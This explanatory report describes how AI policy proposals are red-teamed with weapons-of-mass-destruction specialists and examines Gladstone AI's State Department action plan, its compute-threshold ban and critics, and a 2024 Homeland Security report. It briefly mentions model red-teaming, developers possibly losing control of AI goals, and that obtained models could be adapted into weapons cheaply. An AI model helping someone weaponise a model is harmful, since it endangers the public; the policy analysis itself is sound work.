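# Testing AI policy proposals with weapons-of-mass-destruction experts: how the workshops work and what they miss

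## What it means to red-team a policy

Red-teaming a policy means asking a group of people, called the red team, to attack a proposed rule or government programme to expose its flaws before anyone adopts it. Somebody outside the red team decides what to change in response to its criticisms. For proposals about advanced AI, sponsors have sometimes recruited specialists in weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, to join officials from several government departments.

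The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from wargames. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams whose wider job included challenging its own side's beliefs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses this wider sense, defining a red team as a team that subjects an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions" to rigorous analysis and challenge.

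That definition covers civilian policy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that each of the four UK governments use red teams to challenge the "principles, evidence, policies and advice" behind its planning for national emergencies, according to the text that the Scottish Government reprinted in a progress report, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

### The four parts of a proposal

A critic can divide a policy proposal into four parts: an assumed threat, a measure against it, an actor who must carry out the measure, and a predicted effect. Suppose a rule required any company that trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power (a compute threshold) to let a government office test the model before release, to see whether it helps people make biological weapons. The assumed threat is that a model could give a malicious person real uplift, meaning ability that the person would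 lack without AI. The measure is the threshold plus the test, the actor is the government office, and the predicted effect is that fewer dangerous people get help. A critic can challenge any of these parts, and a flaw in one can be enough for the proposal to fail.

A red team tests a policy's account of the threat by starting with the assumptions behind it. If that account is wrong, careful drafting of the other three parts won't save the policy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines how well the US federal government could handle three AI emergencies, lists five assumptions behind its scenarios. These include that AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research, and that developers may be unable to control the goals of the systems they build. The paper says some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five assumptions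 were false, and it presents the scenarios as plausible, not certain. Most drafts are less open about their assumptions, so the Ministry of Defence tells reviewers to look for unstated ones behind phrases such as "typically" and "experience has shown". Reviewers ask what evidence supports each assumption and what would change if it were wrong, then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported. The ministry cites Iraq as a cautionary case, because a public inquiry found that officials had presented intelligence about weapons of mass destruction with unjustified certainty, though no one knows whether a red team would have changed the decision.

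Another way to red-team a policy measure is to ask how a company could obey it and carry on as before. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) did this for the EU AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They looked for conduct that complies with the letter of the law, defeats its purpose, and saves the company money. They sorted the results by whether a company escapes the Act's scope, uses an exemption, or moves into a category with lighter duties. For example, the Act's definition of an AI system requires some degree of autonomy, so a company could put a person between the model and the decision, describe the model's output as advice, and argue that the Act does not apply. The harm may remain, since people tend to over-rely on such advice. By the estimates that Yew and colleagues cite, compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines run to €35 million or 7% of global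 revenue, so a company gains most by following the Act's wording while evading its purpose.

Yew and colleagues also note that other scholars regard compute thresholds as a proxy that companies can game. Under the invented rule, a developer could stop training just below the threshold. They admit that they have little evidence of companies doing any of this under the AI Act, which is new, and they rely on precedents from other areas, such as Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. That is weak evidence for predicting how companies will behave, but this matters less for a red team, because a loophole exists in the text whether or not anyone has used it.

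Red-teaming a policy also means checking who would carry it out. Wasil and colleagues recommend that a government agency, such as the US AI Safety Institute or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, hold regular interviews with employees of leading AI companies. An official from either agency would ask which of the two would do it, under what legal power, with which staff, and what happens when a company declines. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, since they also recommend that the government decide which department is responsible for what. The same gap appears in one of their scenarios, where employees of an AI company are alarmed by a new system and might well report it, but don't know whom to call.

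Critics can use a pre-mortem to attack the predicted effect. As the Ministry of Defence describes it, the team assumes that the plan has failed spectacularly, describes the failure, names its immediate causes, and traces each one back to a decision the planners controlled. For example, the team might suppose that the testing rule has been in force for two years and a model has given serious help to someone it should not have. The model may have fallen below the threshold because training had become more efficient. The team could trace that to the drafters' decision to fix the threshold without giving anyone the power to lower it. This gives the drafters a specific flaw to repair, which a general worry about "effectiveness" would not.

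### Neighbouring methods

Several other exercises bring experts into a room (or to a keyboard) and share some of the same vocabulary. They answer different questions.

| Method | What the participants do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy red-teaming | Attack a proposed rule or programme | Where the proposal would fail, and which assumption or clause is at fault |
| Model red-teaming | Try to make an AI model behave harmfully | Weaknesses in that model or its safeguards |
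| Tabletop exercise | Say how they would respond to an unfolding fictional crisis | Missing plans and confusion over who does what |
| Wargame | Make decisions that change what happens next, usually against an opponent | How an opponent might answer a move, and where that could lead |
| Expert elicitation | Give probabilities or estimates, often individually and before discussion | What the experts believe, and how widely they differ |

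Model red-teaming causes the most confusion, because people in AI now usually mean this when they say "red-teaming". Majumdar and colleagues regard the narrowing as a loss. They argue that companies test something they have already built, whereas the older practice questioned a project's assumptions from the start, including whether anyone needed it. Model red-teaming also provides different evidence from policy red-teaming. A tester who gets dangerous advice out of a model learns something about the threat, but not whether a licensing office could have stopped the model's release.

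The Ministry of Defence distinguishes a red team, which criticises a plan, from a red cell, which adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or some other important party. The distinction matters when weapons specialists take part. A biologist who says "this clause does not cover laboratories that work on contract" is on the red team. When she is asked how a hostile group would get around the clause, she is in the red cell, and her answer depends on how well she knows hostile groups, which is a separate expertise from biology.

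Real workshops mix these methods. An organiser may open with a tabletop crisis to get people thinking, collect probability estimates, and only then hand out the draft.

### A workshop from start to finish

Red-teaming a policy starts with a sponsor, the person or body that wants the criticism and can act on it. The Ministry of Defence makes the sponsor responsible for setting the "exam question" and the scope and, where necessary, providing the authority to do the work. "How could a company that meets every requirement in this draft still release a dangerous model?" is a better exam question than "Is this a good plan?" because participants can answer it. The ministry also warns that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team to unfairly attack somebody else's plan. It is at least as easy for a sponsor who wants an endorsement to set a question so narrow that it excludes the plan's main weakness.

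The ministry recommends a team of four to eight people, ideally six, that mixes experts in the subject with intelligent outsiders who do not know it. A smaller team lacks variety, while in a larger one facilitation slows and each person contributes less. The ministry acknowledges that these are rules of thumb. They are hard to apply to a workshop that needs nuclear, biological, chemical and AI specialists plus lawyers from half a dozen departments. A meeting that large would have to split into small groups to follow the advice.

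It is harder to decide how independent the critics should be. The Covid inquiry wanted people from outside government. Ministers agreed that red teams are useful and promised to strengthen the government's own, but they were non-committal about outsiders, as Civil Service World reported in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) describes a red-teaming capability under the Government Office for Science, due in autumn 2026, that departments can call on case by case to test their risk planning. The Ministry of Defence already has an in-house unit that gives its minister independent advice, and Modern Civil Service, a government blog, reported in *Skills* (2023) that the ministry shares its methods with other departments. Insiders know how government works and can read secret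 material, but they may hold back because their careers are in the organisation whose plan they are attacking.

Participants need a briefing before the meeting. For weapons specialists, it has to explain enough about AI for them to judge the proposal, including what current models do, what a compute threshold measures, and what remains in dispute. Whoever writes the briefing has considerable influence over the result. If the briefing presents the threat as settled, participants will probably spend the day discussing the proposed policy without questioning the threat.

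The organiser then gives participants either the draft text or a scenario. Reading the draft helps them find loopholes and raise legal objections, while a scenario is better for finding what the draft omits. Wasil and colleagues use a five-step version of the scenario exercise: name a threat, describe a plausible situation, list ways the government could detect it, list ways to prevent or respond to it, and look for gaps. A scenario can mislead if the people who drafted the policy also wrote the scenario, because they may have chosen a crisis that the policy happens to handle well.

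Each participant then writes down a private judgement before anyone speaks. The Ministry of Defence recommends this for generating ideas, and the case for it is even stronger for probabilities, because people tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. A usable probability also needs a defined event and a date.

Facilitators then lead a discussion. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from CART, a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany, calls these facilitators the "white cell". The ministry recommends some simple ways to limit the influence of rank. Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. Leaders keep their preferences to themselves and stay away from some sessions altogether. Votes are anonymous. Rank is a serious problem because a junior analyst may be the only person in the room who knows that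 a senior official's favourite clause will not work.

Someone has to record each objection, the part of the proposal it applies to, the reasoning behind it, and who disagreed. (Crisis exercises usually produce an after-action report of findings and recommendations.) The drafters then revise the proposal. Majumdar and colleagues, writing about AI systems, want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not created a new problem. They say the exercise is merely performative without these steps. The final check is also useful for policy. For instance, lowering the compute threshold to catch smaller models may give the testing office ten times the work with the same staff.

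Follow-up comes last and is the easiest step to skip. For its new expert panels on national emergencies, each with a chair from outside government, the Cabinet Office has promised to publish the conclusions together with an account of what the government did about them, subject to secrecy rules. With both documents, a reader can match criticisms to changes. With only the final text of a policy, nobody outside can tell whether the red team transformed it or was ignored. The Ministry of Defence warns of something worse than waste here: when an organisation merely goes through the motions of challenge, its confidence in the plan can rise, because the plan now appears to have passed a test. (Psychologists have run experiments on appointed critics, which bear on how much such a role achieves.)

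### Why weapons experts, and why several departments

Gladstone AI, the firm that wrote an AI action plan for the US State Department, had WMD experts from across the government red-team its recommendations and analysis. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that it did so because the national security community has long experience with new technologies and with WMD-scale risks. That claim is broad, so it helps to separate the kinds of experience that could improve a draft.

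Export controls are the closest match. Officials who restrict trade in sensitive equipment have spent decades setting technical limits and watching buyers order just below them, split a purchase or use a front company. A compute threshold is the same kind of limit. People who have worked on weapons inspection know how much access an inspector needs, what can be hidden at a site, and how long disputes over access last. That knowledge applies directly to proposals such as the one by Wasil and colleagues to place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Specialists with security clearances can compare the threat described in a draft with secret reporting on what hostile groups are trying to do, though they may be unable to put their reasons in a public record. Weapons experts are also used to planning for catastrophes that have rarely or never happened, without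 data on past frequency.

None of this makes them experts on AI, and the last kind of experience can distort their sense of how likely an attack is. The Ministry of Defence describes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely because it comes easily to mind. Someone who thinks about biological attacks every working day can easily recall vivid examples. She may be excellent at explaining how a safeguard would fail but no better than anyone else at estimating how often it would happen.

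The workshop has to be "interagency", the US term for work that involves many departments, because no single department holds all the powers that an AI rule would need, and each knows its own best. For the invented testing rule, the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on many civilian goods with military uses, might ask whether its statutes reach a model that never leaves the country. The Energy Department, home of the nuclear weapons laboratories, might ask who would hold the sensitive test questions. The State Department would want to know what allies will do, and the Justice Department would want to know what a prosecutor would have to prove. An author working alone could easily miss three of these four questions. The Cabinet Office gives a related reason for leaving British emergency planning with the department that runs each sector day to day, saying that this department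 has the relationships, expertise and tools.

Departments have interests as well as knowledge. If a department objects that it lacks the authority to act, a lawyer can check that against the statute. But a department that says it should be responsible for a policy may be giving sound advice or defending its territory, so the organiser should record the claim as a position and name the department.

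### Three kinds of result

The phrase "weapons experts red-teamed the plan" can refer to any of three results, and the value of the exercise depends on which one it produced.

One kind of finding is a flaw in the text. For example, a participant might notice that the draft counts computing power for a single training run, so a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing the work into two runs. Anyone can verify this by reading the draft, so it does not matter who spotted it, whether the others agreed, or how many experts were present. But a day without such a discovery may mean either that the text is sound or that the wrong people read it.

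A judgement about likelihood, such as "there is a one in ten chance that a model will give substantial help to an attacker by 2030", is a claim about the world, so nobody can confirm it by rereading the draft. Its worth depends on how well such experts have forecast in the past and on how the organiser collected the numbers. Organisers can also easily create such a judgement by accident. Participants may accept a scenario as plausible for the sake of the exercise, as Wasil and colleagues ask their readers to do, and whoever writes the summary a month later may report that they called it likely.

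Agreement among workshop participants can help a sponsor judge a clause's chances of adoption, for example by showing that Commerce and Justice will both support it. It is much weaker evidence that the threat is real or that the measure would work, because it depends on who was invited and how freely they spoke. The Covid inquiry found groupthink among officials, experts and ministers and called it "a systemic flaw", as Civil Service World reported in *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. Those people had agreed with one another, yet the country was badly prepared. Agreement can even grow as the text gets worse. If the departments cannot settle who runs the tests, the drafters can write that "appropriate authorities" will run them, and everyone can sign.

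## The AI action plan commissioned by the US State Department, 2022 to 2024

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up, began briefing US officials on the dangers of advanced AI in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team's job, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers found an office whose job it was, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, where teams have an interagency mandate covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who then ran the brothers' firm, Gladstone AI. In October 2022 the bureau sought bids for a report that could inform a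 decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors.

Gladstone, a firm of four people, won the contract, which was worth $250,000 according to public records found by Time. The bureau was therefore paying the firm to assess a danger the firm had already warned it about. This was not improper. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat, in *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, that security agencies routinely commission such reports when they lack the capacity to understand a fast-moving technology themselves. But a client without that capacity can't easily check the report it receives, so it is more important to know who else tested the firm's work.

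The firm delivered its work in stages. In November 2023 it submitted a 128-page account of the threat, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023). The survey argues mainly from scale. Models trained with more computing power and data had consistently been more capable, and the computing power behind the leading models was growing fourfold each year. From this, and from what researchers at AI companies told them, the three authors concluded that AI would "plausibly" introduce WMD-level risks within four years. They also thought it "very likely" that within three years AI systems would show at least some of the capabilities they listed, which included carrying out catastrophic malware attacks and helping to design biological weapons.

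The 247-page action plan followed on 26 February 2024 and became public on 11 March. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say in *Defense in Depth* that they developed it over thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. They were experts in security and computing, and people from the US, UK and Canadian governments, cloud computing providers, AI safety organisations and the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the firm also sought out people sceptical of AI risk, and spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff inside the companies.

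### The five lines of effort

The plan groups its recommendations into five "lines of effort", a military planning term for sets of related tasks.

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards | An AI Observatory to track the field; temporary safety rules for developers; an interagency task force to oversee them; controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, including exports |
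| 2. Preparedness | Interagency working groups; training for officials; an agreed set of warning signs; contingency plans built on scenarios |
| 3. Research and standards | Federal money for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under control; safety and security standards |
| 4. Domestic law | A licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers |
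| 5. International law | Agreed safeguards; an International AI Agency to verify them; a supply-chain regime run with allies |

The plan deliberately has the executive branch act first, within one to three years, using powers it already has. That would allow time for training and planning, and then for Congress to pass permanent law, a stage the plan puts at four years or more. The international measures would extend the domestic ones. Harris and colleagues call the approach "defense in depth": several controls overlap so that no single failure is fatal.

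Existing laws may not authorise the interim rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI policy who read the full text, wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that the plan names four laws that might, including the Defense Production Act, but acknowledges that they might not apply. The fallback is to ask companies to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz doubted they would do.

### What Gladstone has said about the workshops

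The claim that weapons experts red-teamed the plan comes from Jeremie Harris's interview with GZERO Media. He said that Gladstone held "unprecedented workshops" for "representatives and WMD experts from across the US interagency". The participants discussed AI and its national security risks, and Gladstone "had them red-team our recommendations and analysis".

That sentence shows that there was more than one workshop and that some participants attended as department representatives rather than as weapons specialists. The critics had the analysis to review as well as the recommendations, so their task at least included the account of the threat.

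Harris did not give the dates, the number of workshops or participants, the departments that sent people, the agenda, the objections, or the changes the firm made in response. The plan's 13-page executive summary and the articles in Time and VentureBeat do not mention the workshops, and Mowshowitz went through the plan section by section without discussing them.

These accounts therefore omit most of the details a reader would need to judge how informative the exercise was. The dates matter because a workshop in the middle of 2023 could have reshaped the plan, while one held a few weeks before delivery could have led to little more than corrections. The mix of specialists matters because someone who has negotiated inspections can test the proposal for an international agency, but a microbiologist is better placed to judge the survey's claims about biological weapons. It would also help to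 know whether the participants read a draft or heard a presentation, and whether Gladstone or the bureau chose them, since an organiser can choose critics who already agree. This problem arises again with Team B, a 1976 review of US intelligence estimates, and in psychologists' experiments on appointed critics.

There may be good reasons for the silence. Officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them, and some of what weapons specialists know is secret. But a firm could still publish an unattributed list of objections and note what it did about each. The Department of Homeland Security also consulted specialists on AI and weapons, and it published its own report in 2024.

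Without such a list, readers cannot tell whether every participant missed a flaw in the published text, or many of them pointed it out and the authors decided to leave it in. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that "some of our recommendations may be flawed" and ask for subject-matter experts to vet them.

### The proposed ban on large training runs

The plan's authors, outside experts and later events have all exposed problems with its most drastic recommendation, which is that Congress make it illegal to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, and developers would need its permission to train or deploy models above a lower threshold. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. Time reported that the authors expected the ban to "moderate race dynamics"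 between developers and help slow the chip industry's progress towards faster hardware.

Mowshowitz broadly supported the plan's tiered structure but thought its example threshold for a ban was too low. The tiers are based on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. In the four-tier example, which he reproduced, Tier 2 begins at 10²³ operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4, for models considered too dangerous to develop for now, at 10²⁵. He cited an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If that is right, the example would have put GPT-4 in the forbidden tier, although Time had described the suggested limit as "just above" GPT-4's level. Mowshowitz concluded that the plan was meant to take the industry back from where it already was, and he thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic line for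 an outright ban.

Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied in a comment that Mowshowitz had misread it. He said the thresholds were all "solely examples and not actual recommendations", meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set, and that the plan included this caveat in several places. He added that the field was moving too fast for any concrete figure to stay valid. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but pointed out that people would see the figures in isolation and treat them as a proposal, so the warning had to appear wherever the figures did. He was surely right, since he had made that mistake himself after reading much of the very long document with some sympathy, and a sentence beside the chart would have prevented it.

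#### Flaws that the authors concede

A deeper problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The survey calls these algorithmic improvements and notes that, once known, they cost nothing extra to apply. The action plan accepts that if the trend goes far enough, it "could ultimately become impractical" to control the spread of advanced AI by controlling computing power. It suggests that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but concedes that this could harm the US AI industry and might prove unworkable.

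This flaw is more damaging than it would be in a plan that used computing power only once. The licensing tiers, the chip export controls and the monitoring behind the proposed international agreement all depend on computing power. Overlapping controls protect against a single failure only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Liability, the security rules for companies and the contingency planning depend much less on computing power.

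The plan would tighten controls on the manufacture and export of advanced chips, and it suggests tying export licences to on-chip technology that could reveal whether a buyer was using the chips for a large training run. Its second concession is that heavy regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries. The US would then lose influence over the supply chain, and with it the means of enforcing the ban abroad. Mowshowitz reports a third concession, that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that countries are keeping to such an agreement. It appears in a short passage on open challenges at the end of the international chapter.

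#### Objections from outside

Time gave a summary of the ban to Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen thought the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban. Existing policy used compute thresholds to decide which developers faced extra transparency and regulatory requirements, and he saw no reason for the government to start using them to make training illegal without an outside shock. Mowshowitz replied that Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier, and the US had since introduced one.

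Allen's objection about adoption leaves open whether the ban would work. His other objection is about the effect of a different proposal in the plan, that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Allen asked whether developers of open models would simply move to Europe, where US law does not apply. Mowshowitz made the same point about the compute tiers, predicting that thresholds as low as those in the example would drive development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as the UK. Edouard Harris acknowledged that the proposal on open models was difficult. He told Time that the firm had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid it, but that a company can never take back a model once it has published the weights.

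Readers of Mowshowitz's post also argued that a legal limit on computing power would give companies a strong reason to find methods that need less of it, which would speed up the trend that defeats the limit. Another reader drew the opposite policy conclusion from the same trend, saying that regulators should start with a threshold that looked absurdly low because they would probably never lower it later. The choice between a low threshold and a high one depends largely on whether a future agency could in practice tighten its own rules, as the action plan would formally allow.

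#### Breakout time

Harris and colleagues decide where to set a threshold using an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current state of the art. Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" similarly, for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The plan illustrates the idea with rules designed to keep the breakout time for a GPT-4 equivalent at 18 months under worst-case assumptions. Emergency planning officials would say how much warning they needed, and regulators would adjust the thresholds to provide it.

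In its simplest form the calculation is a division:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves)

Take the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, and suppose that each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 might manage in practice. Over 18 months, about 47 million seconds, one chip would perform some 1.9 × 10²² operations. An actor would need about 1,100 chips to finish on time. A regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would therefore have to stop anyone outside the licensing system from gathering more than that. (These are round numbers for illustration, and the plan's own assumptions may differ.)

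Algorithmic progress shortens the time even if nobody acquires another chip. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year. After one year at that rate, the same 1,100 chips could produce a GPT-4 equivalent in six months, and after two years they could do it in two months, unless the 18-month figure already includes such progress. To keep the original warning time, the regulator would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year.

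The same arithmetic undermines the tiers. After three years of threefold annual improvement, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, which moves it from the forbidden Tier 4 down to Tier 2. As a safeguard, by Mowshowitz's account, the example also counts a Tier 2 model as Tier 3 if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. A GPT-4 equivalent would presumably pass, so it would need a licence but would not be forbidden, even though it could do everything the ban was meant to prevent.

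Breakout time also assumes the actor has to train a model from scratch, but the survey describes easier routes. Open models were in some cases less than a year behind the best proprietary ones, and someone who obtained a model, legally or by theft, could adapt it as a weapon for hundreds of dollars. An attacker who can download a suitable model doesn't need 18 months or 1,100 chips. The compute limits therefore protect much less without the unpopular proposal on open weights, which helps explain why the plan kept it.

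#### What later progress did to the threshold

Companies went on to train models well beyond GPT-4, and many developers can now reach the level that the plan's example treated as the frontier. At the survey's figure of fourfold growth a year, the leading models would have passed 10²⁶ operations little more than a year after one of GPT-4's size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models government thresholds would capture. Even the low end of its range has more than a hundred models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

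This bears out Edouard Harris's warning that any concrete figure would go out of date. It doesn't show whether a ban would have been wise, because nobody tried one. Supporters of a ban could reply that models quickly passed the threshold without the proof of safety they had demanded, which is exactly what they wanted to prevent. But the speed of the change shows how much the plan leaves for the agency to decide. An agency that kept its 2024 threshold would by now have outlawed a large part of the industry, but raising the threshold each year to match the market would have stopped nobody.

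### Objections to the evidence and the authors

Some critics attacked the plan's evidence rather than its recommendations. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the plan but told VentureBeat that a social media post summed up his view. The post apparently called the survey of insiders unscientific, and one person replied that a Twitter poll would have been more representative.

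Mowshowitz made the point more carefully. The authors quoted three of about 200 people interviewed to show that AI companies were unprepared for losing control of their systems. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people, quoted on their biggest worries. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of all the interviewees thought their own company was unprepared. He already believed the companies were taking too few precautions, but he thought the interviews gave an informed sceptic no reason to change their mind.

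He also criticized the probabilities. Some insiders had put the risk of an AI catastrophe during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The question seems to have been about "global and irreversible" effects, and Mowshowitz wondered whether an AI operation that swung a presidential election would count. No such catastrophe is known to have happened in 2024, but with estimates that low, one year without a catastrophe does little to show whether they were accurate.

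Other critics pointed to the authors' earlier opinions. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt noted that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question" on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else to make more. Interest in a thought experiment is weak evidence of bias, but the brothers' years of briefings are better evidence that they held firm views before the work began. They then chose the interviewees, wrote the analysis and ran the workshops where participants criticised it.

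Mark Beall's next job drew the most attention. By the time the plan came out, he had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It launched on 11 March 2024, the day the plan became public, and aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of the year. Beall told VentureBeat that Gladstone had done "a great service with its academic paper" and that "now, the real work begins".

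Jeremie Harris replied that the State Department had asked the firm to serve as "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to any organisation with a vested interest in the outcome. He also said that Beall's committee was entirely independent and that Gladstone had played no part in the timing of its launch. VentureBeat offered no evidence to the contrary. Harris addressed money and control, but not the fact that a co-author held strong views on what Congress should do. Those views are as likely to have shaped the plan as any funder.

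### The government's response

The plan carries a disclaimer on its first page that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the plan. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" that it and the interagency might consult, and that people in AI disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risk. The department also had a 68-page report from its own International Security Advisory Board, released in November 2023. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) quoted the board's warning that AI was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". The tender was meant to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the list of monitored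 risks. The department did not answer when Time asked about the outcome.

Gladstone continued to press its case. The brothers examined security at the leading AI companies and told The Washington Times that they had learned of researchers running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. The firm also wrote a guide for Congress. In its press release for the guide, the firm quoted Steve Bunnell, a former Homeland Security adviser, who said that Gladstone had prepared his department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. His testimonial is not independent evidence, but it fits the brothers' account that they had access to senior officials.

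Governments have adopted some measures that resemble the plan's, though this does not show that the plan caused them. The clearest and earliest case is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) calls this the first living example of a compute threshold. The order came four months before the finished plan, so the plan cannot have produced it, although Gladstone had been briefing officials throughout. Agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under the order by October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). President Trump later revoked the order.

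The first line of effort has fared best. When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, US export rules placed requirements on "controlled models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House (2025) promised to monitor emerging risks from AI and to keep malicious actors from stealing or misusing the technology. Monitoring is the main task Gladstone intended for its AI Observatory. The two plans take opposite approaches to regulation, since the 2025 plan also calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

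The government also has a technical office for evaluating AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does part of the research and standards work Gladstone wanted but has less authority than the task force or agency the plan proposed. In a November 2025 review of US preparedness, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, was still urging the government to fund CAISI sufficiently and make it the interagency lead on AI risks (CNAS, 2025). Technology for checking how people use AI chips was also still at the proposal stage when the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that CAISI and industry build prototypes together.

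The European Union has gone further than the US towards permanent law. Its AI Act places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, including models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The plan's example would have stopped training at that figure, but the EU lets developers go ahead if they meet the requirements. Congress has created neither the licensing agency nor the ban, so Allen's prediction has held.

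## Asking weapons specialists about AI: Homeland Security in 2024 and Wilton Park in 2025

Two months after Gladstone delivered its action plan to the State Department, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a report on AI and such weapons. The office's legal basis is a 2018 law, according to DHS's *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024). It mostly supplied cities with radiation detectors, trained local police and sent detection teams to large public events. Its leaders have said much more than Gladstone about whom they consulted, but nothing they have said shows that anyone looked for ways the recommendations could fail.

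### What the president asked for

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave DHS 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI might help counter them. DHS was to consult specialists in AI and in these weapons from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and organisations that evaluate models (Federal Register, 2023). It then had to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, deployment, publication and use of risky models.

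Those instructions required DHS to consult on AI policy, but they did not require anyone to look for weaknesses in the draft. The same part of the White House order did require such testing for DNA screening. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, and DHS had to develop a framework for "stress testing" that screening and report on the results every year.

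Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office and had been a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Disney, described the process on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). Her team spoke to every major developer of large language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. It wrote the report itself, then "socialized" the findings across other departments "pretty extensively and repeatedly". In Washington, socializing a document means showing it to people before it is final so that nobody is surprised by it.

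That process may well have produced objections, some perhaps severe. But an official who receives another department's draft has good reason to check it mainly for conflicts with her own department's powers and plans. Callahan did not say that anybody was told to look for ways the recommendations could fail. DHS (2024) described "extensive collaboration" in a press release, and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas used similar language in the report, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The recommendations do call for red-teaming, but of AI models by outside experts. On this evidence, the specialists contributed to the report, but nobody was assigned to look for flaws in it.

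The office also needed the report to be well received. While the team was writing it, Congress was deciding whether to let the office expire, and Callahan said afterwards that the report demonstrated the office's "value proposition". The team therefore had little reason to start a public dispute with the companies and departments whose support it needed.

### Findings without a number

DHS sent the 24-page report to the White House in late April 2024 and published it in June. Its central claim was that AI would lower the barriers for everyone, including attackers. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) called it a "stark warning". But Callahan told the podcast that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that she worried less after working on the report.

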